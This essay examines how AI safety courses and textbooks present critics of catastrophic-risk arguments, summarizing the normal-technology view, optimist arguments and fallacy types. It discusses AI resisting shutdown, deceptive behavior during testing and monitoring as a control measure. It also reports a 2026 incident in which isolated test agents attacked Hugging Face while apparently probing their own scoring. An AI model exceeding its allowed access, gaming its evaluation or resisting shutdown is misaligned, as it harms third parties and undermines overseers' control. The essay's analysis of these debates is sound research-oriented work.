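# How AI safety teaching materials present skeptics, optimists and critics focused on present harms

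## What are the teaching materials, and what separates a fair account from a strawman?

AI safety is the field of research on preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence. Newcomers often meet it through the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which textbooks, filmed lectures, online courses and reading lists now explain. Serious people reject this claim or the priority it gets. Most newcomers have not read these critics, so their view of them depends heavily on what the teaching materials assign.

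### The case and its critics

The catastrophic-risk case is the argument that advanced AI could kill very many people or permanently disempower humanity. Someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, companies or states might neglect safety while racing one another, or a careless organization might cause an accident. The most disputed route to catastrophe is loss of control. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarizes the argument for this risk in steps. First, as AI systems become more capable, they will gain agency, roughly the ability to take long sequences of actions toward a distant goal without supervision. Second, their goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, in part because resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different aims would all try to accumulate them. Supporters cite examples from reinforcement learning (training by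 reward) in which designers specified rewards that missed what they wanted, and others in which systems learned goals that went wrong in new settings.

Three groups resist the argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Skeptics doubt that AI will become powerful or autonomous enough, or soon enough, for the argument to hold. A prominent example is the normal-technology view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control by familiar means.

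Optimists about current models agree that AI may become very powerful, but they see the behavior and training of existing models as evidence that people can make it safe.

Critics focused on present harms argue that bias, surveillance, labor exploitation and concentrated power deserve the attention now given to speculative catastrophe. Their complaint is partly about priorities, so a better forecast of what AI will do in twenty years would not be enough to resolve it.

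Skeptics, optimists and present-harms critics disagree with one another. Optimists accept that AI will become very powerful, which skeptics deny. A skeptic may think AI is useful and rather ordinary, while a present-harms critic thinks it is already hurting people, and the two may have only an opponent in common. So a course can't cover "the critics" by assigning just one of them, and a good reply to one group may not answer another.

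### Who writes the materials, and what for

Open textbooks are free to read online, and their writers choose how to describe their opponents. The two main examples are *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and the AI Safety Atlas, from the French organization CeSIA. Hendrycks's book is also available in print and, abridged and updated, as a free three-module course on Coursera. The Center for AI Safety, announcing the book in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, said it aimed to explain how current systems work, why many experts worry about severe risks to society, and how society can manage those risks. Explaining why many experts worry is a legitimate aim, but it differs from explaining why other experts do not. The contents list of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* fits the announced aims, since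 the first chapter is an overview of catastrophic risks, with sections on malicious use, the AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs.

A lecture series is a set of filmed talks. If it has no reading list, viewers know the critics only through the lecturer's summary.

In cohort-based online courses, small groups work through a fixed list of readings with a facilitator. The best known began as AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a reading course that Richard Ngo compiled from 2021 and that BlueDot Impact later ran as AI Safety Fundamentals. BlueDot's current introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, is free and takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. Each participant joins a discussion with about eight others. Student reading groups are less structured. Their members meet at a university to discuss texts, and often borrow a published curriculum. A university syllabus is an instructor's list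 of topics, readings and assignments for a course that usually carries credit.

Money for this work comes largely from people who already accept that the risk is serious. Open Philanthropy (2024), a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended general support for BlueDot under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", and described BlueDot's courses as helping people increase the impact of their careers. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an informal community tally, lists Coefficient Giving as the field's largest funder, with about $400 million in donations in 2025. It would be unsurprising if a course funded this way took the seriousness of the risk as its starting point, though the funding doesn't show that the course is slanted.

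BlueDot is open about recruiting people to AI safety work, and its 2026 page for *AGI Strategy* promises "a launchpad for your AI safety career". The page addresses people who already think that the companies building AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can do) have no serious plan for making it go well, not people who doubt that AGI is coming. Nobody expects a training course for firefighters to spend a week on whether fires are a problem, and a course that recruits people to AI safety can be defended the same way, because its participants have limited hours and need to learn what the work is.

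The comparison fails because informed people do not disagree about fires. BlueDot also promises more than job training. Participants are meant to leave with an opinion on which threats matter and to examine how quickly AGI could arrive, which are the questions in dispute. A course that surveys a dispute succeeds if students can state each side's view in terms that side would accept. A recruiting course can succeed without this, but its recruits will then have chosen a career because of an argument without hearing from its opponents.

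One-sided courses have a reasonable defense. *Closed Classrooms?* (Shields, Avnur and Muravchik, 2025), a working paper on how American and other universities teach contentious subjects, accepts that not every course must include every perspective, so long as students meet the others elsewhere. That may happen at a university with hundreds of courses, but it is less likely for someone whose whole education in the subject is 25 hours online.

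### Strawman, weak man, steelman

A strawman misrepresents a view in a way that makes it easier to refute. The conference paper *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014) gives an example from academic hiring. One philosopher suggests amending a professional association's expensive and stressful interview system. Another replies that completely abandoning the system would be undesirable, which may be true but is not what the first philosopher proposed.

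A weak man is harder to detect because nothing in the account is false. The writer picks a view that some real critic holds and refutes it, although stronger versions exist. In the same paper, a supporter of local food gives several separate reasons for it, including that it saves fuel on transport. Her critic shows that the savings are tiny and calls the whole movement ludicrous. He may be right about the fuel, but he hasn't answered her other reasons. Talisse and Aikin (2006) described two forms of the fallacy in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*. Later work adds a third, the hollow man, in which a writer invents a silly position and attributes it to "some people". Textbooks are prone to this because "some argue that" is a convenient way to begin a paragraph.

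Misrepresenting critics matters so much in teaching because newcomers don't yet know what the critics actually argue. Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that misrepresentation works only on people who are unaware of it, and that the only way to detect it is to know the correct version. A critic would spot the error at once but is not there to correct it.

Still, it is not wrong in itself for a teacher to discuss a bad argument. Many people can hold bad arguments, and addressing them first may improve the discussion that follows. *Don't Feed The Trolls* says that using a weak version becomes fallacious when someone does it to close the argument early or to suggest that the other side is not worth taking seriously. A reader who finds a weak objection in a textbook can therefore check whether a better one follows.

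A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing view, whether or not its holders have stated it. Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, call the improved argument an iron man and hold that some iron men are fallacies too. Suppose a student objects that John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own position, seems impossible because people who know nothing about themselves cannot know what they want. His professor restates this as the objection that Rawls ignores how social relations make us who we are. The student learns something, but that was not his objection. A textbook author who does the same to a skeptic may end up refuting an excellent argument that no actual skeptic holds.

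A textbook can also treat critics unfairly by strengthening the case for catastrophic risk and then setting an old criticism beside the new version. The critic will seem to have misunderstood the argument, when he or she was responding to an earlier version.

### An example: "we can switch it off"

Take the most familiar objection to the loss-of-control route, in three versions of rising strength.

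The first version of the objection is that if a machine misbehaves, somebody will switch it off. The standard reply is that staying on helps a system achieve almost any goal, so a capable system would have a reason to copy itself elsewhere, or to behave well until nobody could stop it. This reply defeats the first version, which depends on the machine waiting passively and a human noticing in time.

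In the second version, the objector responds to that reply by proposing to remove the system's reason and means to resist. Engineers can train systems to accept interruption, and can keep the power supply, the network connection and the switch itself out of the system's reach. Repeating that a system would have a reason to resist doesn't answer this proposal. A better reply is that training might fail in ways that tests do not reveal, and that even a switch that works perfectly is of little use once hospitals and payment networks depend on the system and nobody dares to press it. This refutes the claim that a reliable switch is sufficient for safety, but not the claim that switches help.

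In the third version, many safeguards replace the single switch. Operators give each system only the permissions it needs, other systems and human auditors watch it, companies deploy it first where mistakes do little harm, and regulators and insurers penalize those who skip these steps. Adoption is slow enough for failures to show up while they are small, so a catastrophe would require many independent layers to fail together. This is close to the normal-technology view, and neither earlier reply defeats it. A defender of the catastrophic-risk case has to argue that the layers are not really independent, that competition will remove them, or that AI will improve faster than institutions can adapt. Those are empirical claims about firms and governments as much as about machines, and a paragraph is too short to settle them.

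A textbook that attributes the first version to Narayanan and Kapoor is using a strawman. If it instead quotes a real commentator who said "just unplug it", refutes him, and moves on, it is using a weak man. An author who constructs the third version independently has made a steelman, but that isn't necessary here because people who hold a very similar view have published it.

### Six tests of fair presentation

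In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a student does not do justice to opposing arguments by hearing them only from his own teachers, with refutations attached. He must hear them from "persons who actually believe them", and in their most persuasive form. Mill wanted a devil's advocate to supply the strongest arguments only where no real opponents exist. AI safety arguments have plenty of real opponents, so a steelman is second best here. Mill also made an exception for subjects like geometry, where all the argument is on one side, but forecasts about AI clearly don't qualify.

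Three of the following tests (own words, strength and last word) come from Mill's standard, and the other three from the practical work of reading a syllabus.

1. Presence: is the view there at all? Search the reading list or index for the holders' names, then for the view itself, because an objection can appear without its owner.
2. Own words: do students read someone who holds the view? Check who wrote each assigned text.
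3. Placement: is the text a core reading, which every student is expected to read, or an optional one, and does it come early or late? Note its heading and its week.
4. Strength: is this the strongest published version? Compare it with the statement that the view's holders themselves treat as their main one.
5. Last word: who speaks last? Read whatever comes directly after the critic, and see whether students learn of any answer the critic has given.
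6. Currency: is this the view as its holders now state it? Compare the date of the text with the date of the course and of the holders' latest work.

A course can do well on one test and worse on another, as figures that Shields and colleagues collected from a large database of syllabi show. About 35 percent of the courses that assign Judith Jarvis Thomson's famous defense of abortion rights also assign an opposing essay by Don Marquis, so they pass the test of presence. But Marquis does not reply to Thomson directly, and the book-length works that do are rarely assigned, with one appearing in 29 syllabi and another in two. By the working paper's standards, many courses that pass the test of presence would therefore do worse on strength.

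They also sensibly accounted for publication dates. To find out how often teachers pair Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow*, a book on race and American prisons, with a rebuttal by the law professor James Forman, they excluded courses from before the rebuttal was available. Of the 4,309 remaining courses, 149 assigned both. The same rule has to apply to AI reading lists. A list from 2021 can't be faulted for omitting an essay from 2025, unless someone revised the list in 2026.

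Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a view is present, but two fair-minded readers may disagree about which statement of it is strongest. The tests also don't establish which critics are worth including. Shields and colleagues restrict themselves to disputes among the most informed people and exclude cranks, which seems right, but the way a field draws its boundaries can also exclude critics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that researchers often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal to AI safety, even though common definitions of the field would include them. They add that such boundaries shape what people in a discipline are expected to read. A present-harms critic may therefore be left off a reading list without anyone having considered and rejected the argument.

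### What a syllabus cannot show

All six tests apply to documents, and the teaching itself may be more or less fair than the documents suggest. According to a review of syllabus research quoted in Faculty Focus, a publication on college teaching, instructors use syllabi to describe their best intentions for a course. An instructor with a one-sided reading list might spend an hour defending the skeptics, and one who assigns Narayanan and Kapoor might introduce them dismissively. Discussion takes up ten of the 25 hours in BlueDot's course, and you can't tell from a reading list how a facilitator responds when a participant doubts the whole premise.

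Shields and colleagues consider this objection to their own study and grant that professors may well teach one-sided lists in an open spirit. They reply that such teaching is still no substitute for hearing from the critics themselves, and ask whether defenders of the present lists would accept the same excuse if the imbalance ran the other way. This reply is good on whether critics appear in their own words and where their work is placed, since most students will not read a text that nobody assigned. It is weaker on who gets the last word, because in a live discussion that may be a student.

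## What do skeptics and the normal-technology view argue?

To judge whether a textbook gives the strongest version of a view, a reader has to know which text its proponents treat as their main statement. For the normal-technology view, that text is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of about 15,000 words that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Some university courses already assign it, including one at Aalborg University.

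### Why a better model does not change the economy overnight

Narayanan and Kapoor first distinguish four things that people call "AI progress". Invention means developing new methods, such as large language models. Innovation means building products with those methods. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the broader spread of use, which sometimes happens only after companies reorganize or legislatures change the law. Invention can be very fast, but a method affects the economy only through products that people use, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect building those products and spreading their use to take decades.

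The normal-technology view's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing plants until they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics.

Narayanan and Kapoor think even a very clever system could not skip these stages, because building useful applications takes experience of the world, which arrives slowly. AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced data that improved the driving further, but the process took over two decades because mistakes on a road are dangerous. Many firms also depend on knowledge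 that nobody has written down. Using AI to discover something new, in medicine or economic policy for example, may require experiments on people, which no society will allow at unlimited speed.

AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that complex models fail in ways their developers miss. The medical software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the data already indicated the diagnosis the tool was supposed to predict.

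These examples are good evidence about hospitals and courts, where regulators and lawyers slow adoption, but weaker evidence about software companies, which can adopt a tool the day it appears. For ordinary work, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on usage figures instead. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks, the standardized tests developers use to compare models. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, and lawyers spend most of their time on work that no exam measures.

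### Superintelligence and control

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual argument for loss of control, which holds that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are smarter, so something smarter than humans would dominate us. They reply that intelligence is badly defined across species and that the relevant quantity is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have vastly more power than people did ten thousand years ago, with nearly the same brains, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI.

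This reply works only if the people add something, and in chess they don't. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a human playing alongside a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. Their argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that few important tasks resemble chess, and they make two predictions that could prove them wrong. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction covers only persuasion that works against a person's interests. One study they discuss tested whether a model could talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, but they don't count success at that as evidence of a dangerous ability, because people often give to charity anyway.

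Narayanan and Kapoor base their account of control on the distinction between capability and power. An AI system might become more capable and gain power as a result, and humans might then lose control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making a system's aims match those of its developers or users. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will keep growing, but would try to keep capable systems from gaining power. They would give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, install automatic cut-offs, make its actions reversible and use simpler programs to monitor more complex ones. More and more human jobs would consist of specifying and supervising what machines do.

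Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to pay to keep AI under control because uncontrolled AI is bad business. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was careful and came to lead the market, while Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. They also give a counterexample from social media, where competition from TikTok pushed other companies to fill their feeds with more algorithmic recommendations. Market forces arguably did not protect the public, and regulators were slow to act, in part because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a feed than a crash to a faulty car. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some uses of AI will be more like social media than self-driving cars. They deserve credit for including the example, but they don't give the reader a way to tell in advance which uses those will be.

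Narayanan and Kapoor are less dismissive of misalignment than their reputation suggests. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They argue that a system that took an order to make paperclips so literally that it seized the world's resources would have failed much simpler tests first. A system that behaves well during tests and badly once it has power is a harder case. They note that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior, but treat it as an engineering problem, in which defenders can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to catch the deception. Treating deception as an engineering problem does not show that anyone will solve it in time, so much depends on protections outside the model.

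Because of those protections, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they think it makes more sense to improve email filters, browsers and staff training than to build a model that refuses. They also worry that if a few firms control all capable models, one leak or shared flaw could affect everybody. But they acknowledge that releasing models openly would help if AI is a normal technology and could be disastrous if it is not.

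### What they do not claim

The normal-technology view does not depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor complain that disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, drew readers to their essay. They had predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so the quality of one model neither supports nor refutes their view.

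Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in the essay's second sentence, and they expect it to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. The word "normal" in the title is partly why readers think they expect small effects. In the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity sounds rather abnormal. Narayanan answered that he and Kapoor are not AI skeptics and would not spend their careers on a technology they didn't take seriously. They had already written in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

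Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptics only in a narrow sense. They doubt that AI will become autonomous enough, soon enough, to escape human control. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a skeptic about capability. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he forecast that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and pointed out that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had not proved reliable. A textbook that lists what new models can do may answer Marcus well, but the list would not address Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

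Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and they describe what they consider the median outcome without estimating its probability. They treat human control as something people have to choose and devote resources to. Their guide adds that readers can accept their economic claims and reject their safety claims, since the two rest on largely different arguments.

### AI that builds AI

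Critics of the essay often start with the possibility that AI will do AI research. If models design better models, which in turn design better ones, decades of progress might fit into a few years. This is called recursive self-improvement. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US policy group, forecasts that leading laboratories will automate large parts of their research during 2026. It also forecasts that within a year or two their effective workforces will grow from thousands of workers to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them software.

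Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the obstacles lie mostly outside the laboratory, where better system design cannot remove them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) gives the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Even a drug that AI invented in an afternoon would still have to go through that testing. He also doubts that self-improvement will improve all abilities equally. Near-term systems may make themselves much faster and cheaper, because speed and cost are easy to measure, but nobody knows how to score creativity.

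*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how far AI research has been automated. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor include the study in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, under the headline that agents can't yet do open-ended research. The word "yet" matters because two cases can show that the agents fell short, but not how long they will continue to.

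In *Lab vs. Life*, software engineer Steve Newman (2025) traces the disagreement to whether AI progress must depend on feedback from real use, in one industry after another, as the essay's argument requires. Supporters of fast timelines can reply that AI can learn programming inside the laboratory, and that a system superhuman at programming may have picked up general abilities that let it learn other jobs with little feedback. If so, the comparison with self-driving cars fails. AI might also adapt to existing workplaces, whereas factory owners had to rebuild theirs to suit electric motors. Newman fairly reduces the essay to a prediction, that no fast path leads to AI so general that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice, that people will keep supervising AI even when it is tempting to stop. History supports the prediction better than it supports the assumption that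 people will make that choice.

The history of electricity and the internet is a useful guide to AI only if AI is the same kind of technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that it is not, because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. That may be true, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a very large change and still expect it to take decades. To answer them, critics need a reason to expect AI to spread or escape control faster, and the main candidate is AI that builds AI.

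### Harm without customers

Even if hospitals are slow to adopt AI, criminals can still adopt it quickly. The journalist Derek Thompson raised a version of this worry in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs but pointed to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and argued that AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee.

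Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption. Their case on misuse therefore rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Programs that find security flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, but they became mainly defensive tools because defenders could use them freely and knew their own systems best. With biological weapons, an attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn skills that no text conveys, and governments can make each of these harder.

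This answer is reasonable for attackers with limited means, but it depends on defenders doing the work. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and that the US federal government has a poor record of preparing for such risks. A supporter of nonproliferation can use the same facts to argue that restricting the models is the only measure likely to happen.

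A system can also do damage before its release. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that OpenAI was supposed to have isolated about 1,200 agents from one another, and that some 700 of them joined the attack. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, discusses the case alongside a May incident at RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, and warns that similar events may go unreported.

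The Hugging Face attack is hard to reconcile with the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They could reply that running agents that can reach other companies' computers already counts as deployment. They could add that the test environment's isolation failed, and that isolation is an ordinary control of the sort they recommend. Both replies have some force, but the first requires a definition of "deployment" that covers nearly everything a laboratory does, and the second means accepting that a leading company with strong reasons to contain its own agents failed to do so.

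### The agreement with the AI 2027 authors

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published two weeks before the essay, in which AI takes over AI research and soon afterwards surpasses humans at everything. Journalists often present the scenario and the essay as opposites. In November 2025 the two groups of writers published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

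The most important points of agreement concern "strong AGI", which they define as systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Until such systems exist, both groups expect AI to behave as a normal technology. If someone builds and deploys them within the next decade, both agree that things will not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will then have failed or stopped being useful. The groups disagree about whether this will happen. The median forecast dates of the three *AI 2027* authors who signed were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build strong AGI through laboratory work alone, and expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

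The groups agree on safety more than either text suggests. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't catch. They also agree that AI should not control critical systems, that companies should submit to independent audits, and that a rapid jump in capability in secret would be dangerous. They still disagree about what happens later. Kapoor and colleagues report that the *AI 2027* group considers solving alignment essential for strong AGI, because it expects other forms of control to fail as systems become superhuman.

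A course would therefore mislead its students if it presented the two texts as a forecast of disaster and a forecast of calm, or if it taught that the truth lies in between. The two groups disagree about what causes change, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining the two views may produce an inconsistent one.

### What 2026 has shown

Thompson accepted the economic half of the view because of figures from spring 2026. As Kapoor and Narayanan report them, American growth was average, unemployment was below five percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Narayanan reports that the models' accuracy rose sharply, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

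Reliability here combines ten to twelve measures, including whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time, copes with small changes and detects its own failures. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same seven tasks in ten, so a firm can hand it those seven, or it might fail at any task three times in ten, so the firm can't leave it alone with any of them. Both agents get the same benchmark score. This helps explain why firms remain cautious even though models have improved so much. However, the researchers who measured reliability also proposed the theory their results support, and a combined index does not have to change at the same pace as accuracy.

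The figures count against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026. They are much weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, because its authors told Kapoor and colleagues that they too expect the world of early 2029 to look basically as it does now, so both groups predicted an unremarkable labor market. Better evidence would show whether laboratory gains carry over to new jobs without years of practice in each, but nobody has measured that well.

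Narayanan and Kapoor have since adjusted their position on export controls and self-improvement. In 2025 they listed hardware export controls among the nonproliferation policies that governments should reject. In 2026 they called American chip export controls a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree, and said that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, though they still doubted that either achieves much. Their 2025 guide presented the framework as valid even if AI began to improve itself, though they admitted in a footnote that successful self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. A course that assigns only the 2025 essay will miss both changes.

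### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Older skeptical arguments still circulate in teaching materials, partly because they are short. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved from social animals among whom high status brought food and mates. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they could be highly intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone. Zador and LeCun were more worried about what people would do with AI.

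This is a convincing reply to films about vengeful robots, but the standard argument for loss of control does not assume a drive to dominate. In a Facebook exchange that autumn, the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that a robot whose only aim is to bring coffee will fail if somebody turns it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent this even without a survival instinct. LeCun answered that no competent engineer would build a powerful machine with such a crude aim and no safeguards, and that designers would correct bad aims as they found them. His answer is better than the original article, and it makes the dispute one about engineering practice, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor later framed it.

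The Hugging Face attack partly supports each side. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scoring them. As Zador and LeCun would have predicted, that is not a lust for power. But hundreds of agents still attacked a company's systems in pursuit of this narrow aim, which is much closer to what Russell had described.

### Grace's gaps in the basic argument

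In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that the usual argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI does not establish its conclusion. In her summary, the argument is that superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, that those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and that the future will then very likely be bad. She lists gaps in each step. She does not dismiss the danger, however, and two months later she published an essay urging people to consider slowing AI down.

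Companies want systems that pursue goals, since a program that can book a trip is worth more than one that can only describe it. But goal-pursuit comes in degrees. A booking program that tries a second airline when the first is full is pursuing a goal, but that doesn't tell us whether it would go to extreme lengths to succeed. The argument for catastrophe needs systems that pursue some outcome consistently, across all situations and almost regardless of what it takes. Grace argues that we don't know how strongly commercial pressure pushes toward such systems, or how far it would have to push before they became dangerous. Since 2022 companies have built agents that work independently for much longer, so the pressure is evidently real. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that systems may also become dangerous at a less extreme level of goal-pursuit than the argument describes. Neither observation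 shows that these systems would pursue a single aim for years, which a takeover would seem to require.

Another gap she identifies is that the argument as a whole seems to prove too much. If superhuman ability and imperfect goals were enough for catastrophe, corporations should have destroyed us already. A large corporation can do things that no individual can, such as design an airliner, and it pursues profit, which is not the same as human welfare.

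The natural reply is that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. A company is also limited by how fast its staff can think, and it can't copy its best engineer a million times. These differences are real and may well be decisive, but they were missing from the argument as Grace stated it. Anyone who relies on them has to add and defend premises about speed, copying and independence from human workers. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will have that independence.

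## What do optimists about current models argue?

Optimists about current models expect people to control AI systems even if those systems soon work independently and outthink people, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny will happen. The optimists' best-known texts date from 2023 and 2024, when the leading AI products were chatbots.

Machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope present the optimists' case on a website called AI Optimists. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, a profile of Pope, reports that he won the $50,000 first prize in Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI in September 2023. Open Philanthropy also funds BlueDot, so at least some funders of AI safety courses knew the optimists' arguments early on.

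### More control than parents have

Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about one percent in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). Byrnes quotes the essay's main passages and replies to them in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

The essay compares training a model with raising a child. Parents can set an example, praise and punish, but they have no way to adjust a child's brain directly. Developers can adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers its behavior depends on, and the usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how to change each one slightly so that the model does better. Belrose and Pope argue that since most children turn out reasonably well despite their parents' crude tools, developers should do better with their much more precise ones.

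Developers also choose everything a model sees. They can reset its memory after each experiment, so nothing it learns in one test helps it in the next. Belrose and Pope expect gradient descent to remove a secret plan, because the parts of the network that store the plan could be doing something useful instead.

*AI is easy to control* calls models "white boxes" because developers have access to their weights. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that having the weights is far from understanding them. Pope answered that gradient descent works even if nobody understands the network. That is true, but gradient descent only corrects faults that affect the training score. A developer who can't interpret the weights needs another way to find faults that don't affect the score.

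Byrnes thinks the comparison gives parents too much credit. In his view, children are kind largely because evolution gave them drives toward compassion and fitting in, and nobody knows how to specify those drives for a machine. He also expects future AI to work more like a brain than like today's language models, and people can hide a desire for years without their brains erasing it. If a system keeps learning while it works, its weights will have changed by the time anyone applies the results of a test.

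Belrose said that her arguments do not require future AI to resemble a language model, and that experimenters could include continued learning in their tests. Byrnes agreed that many of the optimistic claims would be plausible if developers kept training AI as they do now, but he also found some pessimistic accounts plausible.

His other objection, which applies to any type of AI, is that people may not use an easy way to control AI even if one exists. Somebody may build a system that single-mindedly pursues a result because the result is profitable, or just to see what happens. Pope had a different worry about human choices. He warned in 2023 that if AI is easy to control, governments and large companies will gain a great deal of power by controlling it.

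### Is training like evolution?

An older argument for pessimism treats evolution as a kind of training. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented contraception. Human abilities also grew far faster than human genes changed. Some researchers expect AI to go through a similar "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behavior does not.

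In the prize-winning essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the human jump had a cause that is absent from AI training. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die. Pope estimates that a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes one. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, each generation no longer had to start from scratch. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no comparable loss of learning to fix, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model directly.

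Pope answers the contraception example by arguing that a person born today learns from today's world, starting at birth. Comparing modern people with their ancestors is therefore like comparing two models trained on different data. The comparison is weak evidence of how a single model will behave when it meets something new after training.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply prompted by the prize, calls part of this account misleading about evolutionary history, singling out the claim that what animals learn dies with them. Many animals do learn from one another, so the contrast with humans is less sharp than Pope needs for his numbers. His conclusion that forecasters should stop citing evolution altogether is also too strong, because even if he has correctly explained one jump, a different mechanism could cause another.

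Pope accepts that AI might improve very fast by doing AI research or collecting its own training data, but he expects safety methods to keep working if it does. As evidence, he lists eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and says he expects no catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance. This is fair evidence about improvements that people made to models less capable than themselves, but weaker evidence about improvements that a more capable AI makes to itself.

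### Counting possible goals

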